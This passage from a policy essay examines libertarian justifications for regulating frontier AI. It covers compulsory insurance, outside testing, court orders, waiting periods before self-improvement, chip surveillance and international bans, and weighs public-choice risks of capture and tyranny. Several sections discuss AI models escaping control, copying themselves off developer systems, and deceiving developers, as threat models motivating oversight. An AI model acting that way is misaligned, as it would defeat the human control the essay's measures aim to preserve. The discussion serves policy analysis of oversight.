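Even a perfect charge would not produce enough research into making AI safe because, as Weil points out, such research is a public good. A company that discovers how to control powerful models and publishes the method protects everybody, including its competitors' customers, but it earns only a small part of what the discovery is worth. A charge gives the company a reason to make its own models safer, but not to help its rivals do the same. Weil suggests prizes, grants and tax credits, and notes that philanthropists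 already fund much of this work.

One libertarian reader of Soares's essay hoped to raise the money through dominant assurance contracts. An organiser asks people to pledge money for a project and promises those who do a bonus if too few others pledge. Anyone who pledges gets either the project or the bonus, so they have less reason to hold back. The reader conceded that this may fail when millions of people must take part, but thought that democracy would fail too. Each voter gains almost nothing by studying which politicians would spend research money well, so good government is itself a public good that people undersupply.

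Jones thinks the amount needed is large. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions combine a low risk with research that does little to reduce it. In the United States, 1% of output is about $850 a person, or $8,500 over ten years. At $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it reduces each person's chance of being killed by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Nobody knows whether the research could achieve this, so Jones has to assume a figure for how effective the spending would be.

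Libertarians disagree about whether the state may collect that money by force, for the same reasons they disagree about taxes for defence. Nozick and Rothbard would forbid it. Mack would allow it if the research protected taxpayers from worse violations of their rights, so he would need evidence of that protection. Mark Friedman's position is harder to apply because he accepts taxes for defence but rejects them for basic science. A test for whether a particular model is deceiving its developers resembles defence, and a general theory of how neural networks learn resembles basic science, but the test may depend on the theory.

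Making developers pay for the research would avoid taxing bystanders. But if developers owe people money for endangering them, the state cannot spend that money however it likes. Nozick's airport example suggests how a libertarian could justify spending it on research. He allowed the airline to pay part of what it owed by soundproofing its neighbours' houses, because this reduced the harm they suffered. Research that makes AI safer benefits the people at risk in much the same way. As with the airline, the developer would still owe them for whatever danger remained.

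## Which measures the arguments would permit

A law that makes an AI company buy insurance and a treaty that lets states bomb its data centre both coerce developers, but they need very different justifications. The arguments so far suggest five questions about any such measure:

1. Does it fall only on people who impose the risk?
2. Could the harm happen without anyone making a further wrong decision?
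3. Is the evidence of danger strong enough to justify this much coercion?
4. Would anything less coercive work?
5. Does it disadvantage anyone so much that the people it protects owe them compensation?

A strict believer in rights cares most about who bears the burden and whether the harm depends on a wrong decision that nobody has made yet. On this view, only a catastrophe exception could justify a measure that coerces bystanders, or that restrains developers before they have done or planned anything wrong. A follower of Mill would weigh the same facts against the measure's benefits. More coercive measures need stronger evidence, so a reasonable suspicion might justify inspecting a model but not permanently banning it. A measure can be permitted even if the state owes compensation for it, though this may make it expensive.

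### Proposals from late 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of a rival company both published proposals on November 30, 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

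Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They want the AI companies to agree on these limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Amodei's outline is more coercive than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. The government would need a federal court's permission to block a model under the draft, but could do so through an administrative process under the outline, which would also let it stop training as well as release. The draft would also override some state AI laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

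Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute takes the opposite view of state laws in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That is a consequentialist reason to prefer a single law. Someone who starts from rights would care more about what the law forbids than about which government passes it.

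None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats want to regulate AI and will control both houses of Congress from January, but a professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

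The table shows what four strands of libertarian thought imply about six measures, ordered from least to most coercive. Asterisks mark the two verdicts that Ball has stated himself. The other verdicts apply each strand's principles to measures that its authors did not discuss, without considering any catastrophe exception.

| Measure | Nozick | Rothbard | Ball | Rule-consequentialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
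| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for loss of control | No | Probably | Yes |
| Outside testing | Yes, for loss of control | No | Yes, through private bodies* | Yes |
| Court order against one model | Yes, if it might escape | Only once it attacks | Perhaps | Yes |
| Waiting period | Only for research that runs without human review | No | Probably not | If the time makes models safer |
| Surveillance of chip owners | No | No | Doubtful | If narrow and cheap |
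| International ban | Only on training that is itself dangerous | No | No* | If temporary and effective |

### Insurance and proof of funds

Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's leaders put compulsory insurance among their main proposals. Amodei wants new regulation to leave existing liability law in place, so that companies remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

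Ball imagines a criminal who uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion, so the victims could recover at most 16% of their losses. A law requiring companies to carry insurance, or to prove they could pay damages, would make more money available to victims.

A follower of Nozick can accept a law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance when the danger is loss of control. If people may forbid a risky release outright, they may also allow it on the condition that the developer can pay for any damage, which interferes with the developer less. The developer would probably not be owed compensation for the premiums, because lower profits do not leave it disadvantaged in Nozick's sense.

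Ball's example is harder to reconcile with Nozick's view, because the damage depends on the criminal's decision. Under Nozick's broad principle, the state may not make Anthropic insure against a stranger's crime. Ball does not rely on that principle, and he regards catastrophic damage as a cost that markets fail to charge for. But he despises "judges and juries second-guessing" how companies design their algorithms. He might therefore prefer insurance that pays whenever a specified loss occurs, without a trial over whether the design was careless.

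Rothbard's theory would permit making a developer pay after its system had injured someone. Requiring the developer to prove beforehand that it had the funds would, under his theory, be force against a company that had not yet attacked anybody.

The amount of insurance required must also match the danger. A student training a small, harmless model could not afford $10 billion of insurance, so requiring it from everyone would ban the student's work without justification. No policy would pay out after extinction, so insurance cannot replace the other measures.

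### Testing by outsiders

Amodei would require government agencies, or private organisations they license, to test every frontier model for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. They would also have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access", which Parekh says is modelled on how supervisors work inside banks.

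Of the six measures, testing has the clearest support from a libertarian writing about AI. Ball wants to place private institutions between the state and frontier developers, and testing suits such institutions. He borrows a phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control but not too much.

A different justification for testing comes from Nozick's rule that people must first check, from the best possible position, that a doubtful act will not violate rights. Evaluators who can read a company's internal records and question its engineers are in a better position to check than outsiders who can only query the finished model. Justifying a test also takes weaker evidence than justifying a ban, since the test would produce better evidence.

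Nozick's rule doesn't support requiring the tests for misuse on Amodei's list, because misuse depends on a customer's later decision. A strict follower of Nozick would therefore make the tests for loss of control compulsory and leave the tests for misuse voluntary. In practice the two kinds of test overlap, because a model that can break into computers for a criminal could also use that skill to escape.

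Rothbard would object to any compulsory testing, because the testers enter a company's premises before it has done anything wrong. One of Ball's readers similarly worried that reviewing models before any catastrophe presumes the harm it is supposed to prevent. Regulators might learn something about cyberattacks by waiting for a first disaster, but they could learn nothing from extinction.

Voluntary testing would be less coercive, and Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company. But Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This is a good reason to compel companies that refuse testing. Companies that already cooperate would lose little if the law applied to them too.

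Anthropic's October draft let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require them to meet standards and hold licences. Under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Libertarians might prefer the draft because they usually trust competition more than licensing, but Hashim cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

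A libertarian can accept Bullock's objection. Competition normally serves the buyer, which here is the developer rather than the people at risk. Letting a developer hire its own evaluator is like letting a defendant hire the judge. Licensing is one way to protect the people at risk, but letting them or their insurers choose the evaluator might work as well and give officials less power.

### A court order against one model

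An order blocking one model can target a particular danger better than any of the other measures. It need not affect other developers, and the government has to give evidence about the model itself.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Libertarians have reason to like this procedure, because Nozick allowed people to restrain others only by reliable methods, and a judge may notice when an official has made a mistake or is acting on a grudge. Amodei's November outline would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". He also wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but "unacceptable" gives officials far more discretion than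 "imminent" does.

Someone who believes in side constraints would object, too, that the draft makes the court consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, the lawyer Nathan Calvin complained that the draft does not also require the court to consider how the public would suffer if the model went ahead. In fairness to Anthropic, the court would already have considered that danger when deciding whether the risk was large and imminent enough.

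Even so, the instruction does not fit either of the main libertarian approaches. If releasing the model would violate people's rights, Nozick would not count the developer's lost profits as a reason to allow it. Nor would he let the state block a release that violated nobody's rights, however much the public would gain from blocking it. A rule-consequentialist would consider the disadvantages of an order, but would consider those of refusing one just as carefully.

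The draft's minimum number of victims is also hard to reconcile with individual rights. A model certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, provided it did no more than $1 billion of damage. Yet each of the 40 has the same right not to be killed as someone in a larger group. A minimum might keep trivial cases out of court, but a death is not trivial. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending the model.

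A court applying the further-decision test may block a model before whichever step could let it escape, whether that is training or release. Rothbard would make the court wait for an overt act. Ball opposes bans on AI development in general, but that does not settle whether he would accept an order against a single model that could help an attacker cripple hospitals.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

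Amodei proposes a speed limit under which a significantly more capable model should not help improve later models for a set period after training, and he suggests that the law make this 60 to 90 days. The limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor, the successor does the same, and people no longer take part. Parekh describes an earlier stage that the industry has already reached, in which AI does much of the work and humans supervise.

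Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which still allows the new model to do safety and security work. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even two weeks would help stop a runaway loop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less impressed. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Häggström took him to mean 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 km/h is more accurate.

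Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months. Whether either delay is long enough depends on what people could learn about each model during its wait.

Nozick's further-decision test separates two kinds of research that a waiting period would stop. Suppose engineers start a process in which each AI system trains the next without review, and one of these systems might escape. Once the process is running, the harm requires no further wrong decision by the engineers. The process resembles the superdevice, and others may forbid it if the risk is large enough. Suppose instead that an engineer asks a new model to suggest a faster training method, reads the answer, and plans to try the method safely. She has endangered nobody,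 so under Nozick's test others may not stop her, even if her work brings dangerous models closer. A law requiring people to review each step would forbid the automated process but allow her work, so it would be less coercive than a waiting period.

Supporters of a waiting period could reply that reviewers might approve work they do not understand, and that the delay gives them time to study the model. A rule-consequentialist could accept this if the reviewers used the time well.

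A compulsory wait may also set a developer back less than a voluntary one. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind another by waiting. A developer who would gladly wait if its rivals did is like the woman who would gladly pay $1.25 for AI inspections if everyone else paid too. But Mack's argument for making her pay does not help justify restraining a rival who endangers nobody.

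Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI becomes, not how fast it improves. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes them as saying that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Amodei's fifth principle is similar. Such a requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Nozick's rule about checking first would.

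But Altman and Brockman also want evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. A theory of rights gives this limit much less support. If a company could prove that its model would never harm anyone, the model's superior intelligence would not violate anyone's rights, any more than a brilliant immigrant violates the rights of less able neighbours. A libertarian could justify the limit only if nobody can be sure that the model is aligned, and the demand for proof of safeguards already covers that case.

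Libertarians of every kind would let companies adopt such limits by contract, but a contract would not bind a company that refused to sign. To enforce the limits against that company, a state would have to show that its project was dangerous. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but this would not be enough by itself, because two models can predict text equally well and behave very differently. Downes doubts that the limits would restrain anyone and says the proposal amounts to having no limits.

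### Watching the owners of chips

Someone with enough AI chips could train a dangerous model in secret, so governments might want to know who owns large numbers of them. Amodei's five principles do not include a general register of owners, but he wants the United States to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, and to stop Chinese customers from using American data centres remotely. Enforcing the ban on remote use would require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers really are.

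Most of the chip owners under surveillance, such as a film studio that uses chips for visual effects, would impose no risk, and the further-decision test protects the others until they plan something wrong. The same objection applies to export controls. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, because he fears how those states would later use it. A chipmaker could voluntarily refuse to sell to them without violating anyone's rights.

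Rothbard would reject both the register and the ban on sales. Mill would probably accept a register, as he did for poisons. Ball does not state a view on chip surveillance in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, but such surveillance could give security agencies some of the control over AI that he wants to keep from them. A classical liberal could treat the export controls as national defence and still reject domestic monitoring.

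There are at least two milder ways to find secret projects. A court could issue a warrant to search one warehouse if its electricity use and a former employee's testimony suggested someone was running a dangerous training project there. The search coerces the owner only after officials have produced evidence. Or a chipmaker could sell its chips only to buyers who agreed to report how they used them. Every strand of libertarianism permits that bargain, since a buyer who dislikes the terms can refuse. It would stop being voluntary if the government threatened to prosecute the chipmaker for leaving the terms out.

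If a catastrophe exception did justify monitoring everyone, the public would still have reason to pay the film studio for its staff's time and any equipment it had to install. These costs are small enough that compensating the studio is practical, but compensating for a loss of privacy is not, because privacy has no obvious price.

### An international ban

Soares advocates a worldwide shutdown, the most coercive of the six measures. Ball opposes all such bans. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

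Amodei also argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of "grim cosmic dice." If he is right, a general ban is too broad because it stops careful companies as well as reckless ones. But the people at risk do not have to trust a company's claim that it is careful, just as people endangered by Nozick's epileptic driver do not have to wait to learn whether he would have crashed.

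A rights-based ban could therefore cover every training run that appears too dangerous on the available evidence, including some that would have turned out to be harmless. It could not cover a developer that proved its model safe, or one that would have to make another wrong decision before anyone was in danger. With these exemptions, the ban becomes a rule against starting a process that appears dangerous without first showing that it is safe. Soares's shutdown is broader, unless no developer could meet that standard.

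Enforcement might require governments to monitor chip owners, tax people who live in countries with no AI industry, and use force against a state that refused to join. To justify coercing the bystanders among these people, governments would need a catastrophe exception and would have to show that orders against particular models were not enough. Such orders might not be enough if some projects were secret, or if a model became dangerous before any court could hear the case.

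Rule-consequentialists would consider whether the ban would work. If only democracies stopped, an authoritarian government might build the same system a year later, and people would have given up the benefits of AI without becoming much safer. In an earlier essay Amodei called for coordination with China, and he now praises the White House for setting up a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. A hotline may help governments learn about a dangerous project, but it does not require either side to stop one. An effective ban would require inspections that both governments trusted and a penalty severe enough to deter either from racing ahead.

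Even a shutdown that left existing models in use would deny a cancer patient a treatment that a later model might have discovered. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, she would have no claim for that loss, because the shutdown would leave her no worse off than people with her disease normally are. She might reasonably think that the principle does not cover the loss that matters most to her.

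## Why governments might misuse a justified power

Even if there is a right to stop a dangerous AI project, giving a government the power to do so might not reduce the danger or protect anyone's rights. All five premises of the case for coercing developers could be true, and officials might still use the power to punish critics, shelter large companies or build dangerous systems of their own.

Libertarians who raise this objection usually rely on public choice, the branch of economics that treats voters, officials and lobbyists as people pursuing their own interests. Public choice economists assume that officials are about as selfish as everyone else, so they ask what officials would gain by using a power well.

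Nozick's theory offers some support for the objection, because he let people forbid unreliable methods of enforcing rights, and a government agency's methods may be unreliable. But his further-decision test applies to the agency too. An agency with the power to block models does not abuse it until some official decides to, just as a warehouse of chips endangers nobody until its owner decides to train a dangerous model. Someone who defends chip sales on this ground can still call creating the agency foolish, but cannot consistently say that it violates rights merely because later officials might abuse their power.

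### Rules that suit large companies

Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. The state can coerce people, which no company may do, and Stigler thought any industry with enough political influence would try to use this power to keep out new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938. Oil refiners preferred import quotas to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

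David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the same accusation about AI when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." If testing a model cost $20 million, for instance, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on the test, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half. Sacks also thought the plan would not work at all for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

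Large companies have sometimes admitted that they benefit from regulation. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in 2018 that a company of its size had the resources to comply with more rules, but that a smaller one might find it harder. Rules can favor large companies even if they make people safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the 2010 American banking reforms, which aimed to make banks safer and led many small banks to close.

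Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of Sacks's complaint if the exemption lasts, but it might not. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, warns that many more models than legislators intended have passed, or soon will pass, the computing thresholds in state AI bills. Exempting small models could also leave unregulated some that worry safety advocates because anyone can download them and strip their safeguards.

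On a rights-based view, an unequal burden does not make a rule unjust. If a start-up's model is as likely to kill people as a large company's, the start-up has no right to impose that risk just because the safety test would cost half its revenue. Regulatory capture becomes unjust when companies get the state to restrain rivals who endanger nobody, or to impose stricter rules than the danger justifies.

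Industries rarely ask for new regulation. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, the economist Sam Peltzman observes that industries often resist new regulation and then gain influence over it once it exists. So the possibility that Anthropic's staff will help write the detailed standards may matter more than the company's request for a law. When the government lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company agreed to help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Rivals may one day have to meet those standards.

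Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public seldom stops this. Suppose a rule costs 200 million users of AI $10 a year each and gives four companies $400 million each. Together the users lose $2 billion, which is more than the $1.6 billion the companies gain. Each company would still find it worthwhile to spend millions on lobbyists to keep the rule, while a user who spent an afternoon fighting it would give up time worth more than the $10 at stake.

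### What officials do not know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why.

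An official who regulates AI would need to know which of many possible models is dangerous. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that developers, despite having full access to their models, cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It questions how a government programme could then certify a model as safe, and concludes that certification would at most create a false sense of security.

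This is a good reason to distrust certificates, but it is also a reason not to release the model. A developer that cannot predict what its model will do does not know that the model is safe either. Under Nozick's rule that people must check before doing something that might violate rights, the developer's ignorance is a reason to delay the release.

Hayek's argument is also weaker here than it is for tin, because even prediction markets could not give a developer a reliable estimate of how likely its model is to kill everyone. His argument does apply to the choice of safety methods. Engineers at different companies will probably find better methods than a regulator could list in advance, so a law that limits the risk a company may impose is likely to work better than one that prescribes how to train a model.

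### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back. Officials, contractors and beneficiaries had come to depend on the new programmes, and the public had got used to them. The government also put old powers to new uses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict commerce with Germany and its allies, and in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the country.

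Higgs described how governments keep some of their emergency powers after a crisis ends. This pattern could be worse for AI than for the cases he studied, because no event like a surrender in war would mark the end of the danger, and every new model would give officials another reason to keep their powers.

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls in a new way. Its process for evaluating frontier models was officially voluntary, but when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to carry out that it shut the models down for everyone. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He complains that officials relied on verbal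 evidence, that no expert evaluation was reported, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

By Nozick's standard, the procedure was unreliable even if the models were dangerous, because outsiders could not check the evidence and Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. The emergency was short, and Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored access around the end of June. But by then Anthropic had promised to report malicious activity to the government and help with the standards, so their relationship did not return to what it had been. Londoño adds that OpenAI delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request.

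### Blame for the harm people can see

In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman described two mistakes an official who approves medicines can make. One is to approve a drug that kills people, in which case newspapers report the deaths and the official's career may end. The other is to reject a drug that would have saved people, who then die without anyone knowing it could have helped them. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore reject or delay too many drugs.

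The same could happen with AI. If a new model led to treatments that prevented 1% of cancer deaths, delaying it for a year would result in about 100,000 more deaths, but nobody could identify the victims. If the model instead helped a criminal kill 50 people, a legislative committee would ask who had approved it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that American regulators take five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while companies often develop a model in months.

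Officials who fear blame have most reason to prevent harms that are visible, embarrassing and survivable. That fear gives them no special reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would survive to blame them. A regulator might spend years stopping chatbots from giving offensive answers and pay little attention to whether a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. A libertarian could reasonably expect such an agency to restrict speech excessively while allowing too much dangerous research.

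### A government with advanced AI of its own

Sacks and Londoño worry mainly about how officials would treat companies. Dean Ball's larger fear, in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, is that security agencies will keep frontier AI for themselves and whoever they consider worthy. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". It would give the government an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the knowledge and wealth that AI could bring. He cites a recent fight between the Department of War and Anthropic as a sign of what may come.

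Such a government might itself be an existential danger, even if everyone survived. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, foreign armies invaded, or soldiers refused to obey. In December 1989, for example, the Romanian army changed sides and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. A ruler whose police and soldiers were AI systems would not have to fear a human mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. If the ruler could also train the systems to serve chosen successors, the tyranny might never end.

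A state that tried to prevent disaster by watching billions of people would need very capable AI connected to cameras, police and weapons. Losing control of that system could be as deadly as losing control of a company's model.

Inspecting AI companies does not give the government ownership of their models. The risk of monopoly is greatest if the government can block a model's release to the public and then use the model itself. Libertarian principles rule out part of this. In Nozick's view, officials have no rights that other people lack, so if a model is too likely to escape for a company to run it, the army may not run it either. This argument is harder to apply when the danger is misuse, because an agency could say that it was keeping the model away from criminals.

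*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, looks for ways to avoid central control. It compares three ways of watching for weapons. Surveillance from above "tends to lead to abuse". If citizens could also watch officials, they could hold abuses in check, but nobody would have much privacy. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, who wrote the paper, prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that show people nothing unless an agreed tripwire has gone off, such as evidence that someone is building a weapon.

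William Binney, an American intelligence official, tried something similar. His system, Thinthread, encrypted the data it collected about individuals, and analysts could read it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The government cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar one without those protections. The episode suggests that engineers can design surveillance that respects privacy, but that a frightened government may choose not to use it.

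The Foresight proposals also have problems. For advanced nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues imagine a network of machines that watch one another. The network would hold "an effective monopoly of force", as Nozick's minimal state does. For AI, they rely on securing the world's computers. They say engineers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s, but that expecting industry and government to rebuild their systems in time now looks like wishful thinking.

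### Comparing the two dangers

A government's intervention reduces the total risk only if it removes more risk from AI than it adds through tyranny and error. In symbols, it helps when

a × f > t + e

where a is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the intervention, f is the fraction of that chance the intervention removes, t is the chance that it leads to a permanent tyranny, and e is the chance that it causes a catastrophe by mistake. Officials might make such a mistake by holding back a careful company while a reckless one abroad overtook it. The formula treats all these outcomes as equally bad and ignores the small chance of more than one happening.

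The table uses invented figures, except that the two starting risks are roughly what surveyed AI researchers and superforecasters have estimated.

| | Higher AI risk | Lower AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk without intervention | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fraction removed | 40% | 20% |
| AI risk removed | 2 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| Added risk of tyranny | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Added risk from error | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
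| Total risk afterwards | 3.5% | 0.9% |

The intervention cuts the total risk by almost a third with the higher figures and nearly doubles it with the lower ones. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous governments are and still disagree about the policy because they disagree about AI. However, nobody has a good estimate of t, and a person who set it at 2 points would reject the intervention in both columns.

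The second column counts against some interventions but not others. A court order against one model might remove the same 0.1 points of AI risk and add only 0.02 points of risk from tyranny and error. Universal surveillance might remove more AI risk but make tyranny much more likely. Each measure therefore needs its own comparison, and the public choice objection is strongest against the broadest powers. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects to a bill that it says would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing.

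A believer in side constraints would not let this sum decide everything. A developer that imposes a 0.5% risk of death on people without their consent does not gain a right to continue just because the only available government is incompetent. The people at risk would still have a complaint against the developer, but no safe way to enforce it.

### Companies also pursue their own interests

Public choice assumes that people in government respond to incentives, and the same assumption gives reason to worry about AI companies. A company that spends three extra months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while the safety benefits go mostly to others. *Radical Optionality* grants that companies want to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations, but argues that pressure to move quickly can lead them to spend too little on safety. Amodei hopes that companies will copy one another's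 good practices, but concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Sacks would leave safety to developers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him describing fears about AI as "a panic". Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen observe that the companies' leaders do not trust themselves or one another to control the technology in an unregulated race.

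Olson's reasoning also suggests that governments may regulate AI too little. Safety would benefit billions of people, but its cost would fall on a few rich companies that can organise more easily. On this view, the likely outcome is a weak law that looks strict, and the overbearing agency Cato fears is only one way politics could go wrong.

Defenders of intervention add that people can repeal a bad law but cannot reverse extinction. Peltzman's account of American trucking partly supports them. In 1971 he served on a committee that wanted to let trucking companies and railways compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee to stop because most House members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything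 the committee had wanted.

Peltzman thinks Ford changed his mind because the old rules had become too expensive. Inflation was rising, and the government was paying for the losses of a bankrupt railway. Voters might take longer to notice the absence of medicines that AI would have discovered, so a bad AI law could last longer than the trucking rules did. A permanent tyranny could not be repealed. The point about repeal is therefore a much better reply to worries about capture and delay than to Ball's.

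### The evidence from nuclear power

Most of Stigler's evidence concerned industries such as trucking and oil, where the usual complaint was high prices. According to a ProMarket retrospective on his article, he "overclaims" when he describes capture as the general rule. Lancieri and Zingales agree with him that political influence distorts regulation but deny that the regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

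Nuclear power is a closer analogy to AI, because an accident could be catastrophic. From the 1950s to 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the American industry. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for an accident. Stigler's theory explains that law well, since the industry gained and the people living near reactors bore more of the risk. Critics complained that the commission could not regulate an industry it was trying to expand, and Congress transferred regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

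The new commission had the opposite reputation. It tightened its rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and did not approve construction of another power reactor until 2012. No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public with radiation. But power companies burned coal and gas instead, and the pollution killed people whose deaths nobody attributed to the commission's decisions. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing dirtier fuels.

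It is hard to say how much of this the regulator caused. High interest rates, cheap gas and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged companies from building reactors. The safety record covers too few reactors to prove that the strict rules prevented a disaster. Still, the history is good evidence that one country can regulate the same hazard too gently and then perhaps too strictly. It does not support the fear of tyranny, because neither commission tried to rule the public. However, a security agency could find many ways to use a frontier model as an instrument of power, while nuclear regulators had little such use for reactors.

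### Limiting the power

The Cato Institute's writers want to restrict the government's role, but not all of them want to abolish it. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, favours solutions that balance the risks without shutting down innovation. Londoño thinks an agency that approved AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines would be "deeply flawed". However, he thinks the White House's improvised controls may be worse, because an agency would at least have to follow a known procedure. He asks Congress for a law that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight. He also thinks officials should publish the reasons for their decisions and allow appeals.

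Courts are the most direct protection against arbitrary decisions, if judges can see the evidence and get technical advice from someone other than the two parties. They are less useful against regulatory capture, because a judge who applies a rule written to suit large companies will still give those companies the result they wanted.

An expiry date makes legislators vote again to keep a power. According to a second Lawfare article, laws without one tend to stay on the books. But renewal can become a formality. For more than four decades, presidents have annually renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An AI law would be harder to renew automatically if officials first had to publish what they had blocked, why, and what they had learned about the danger.

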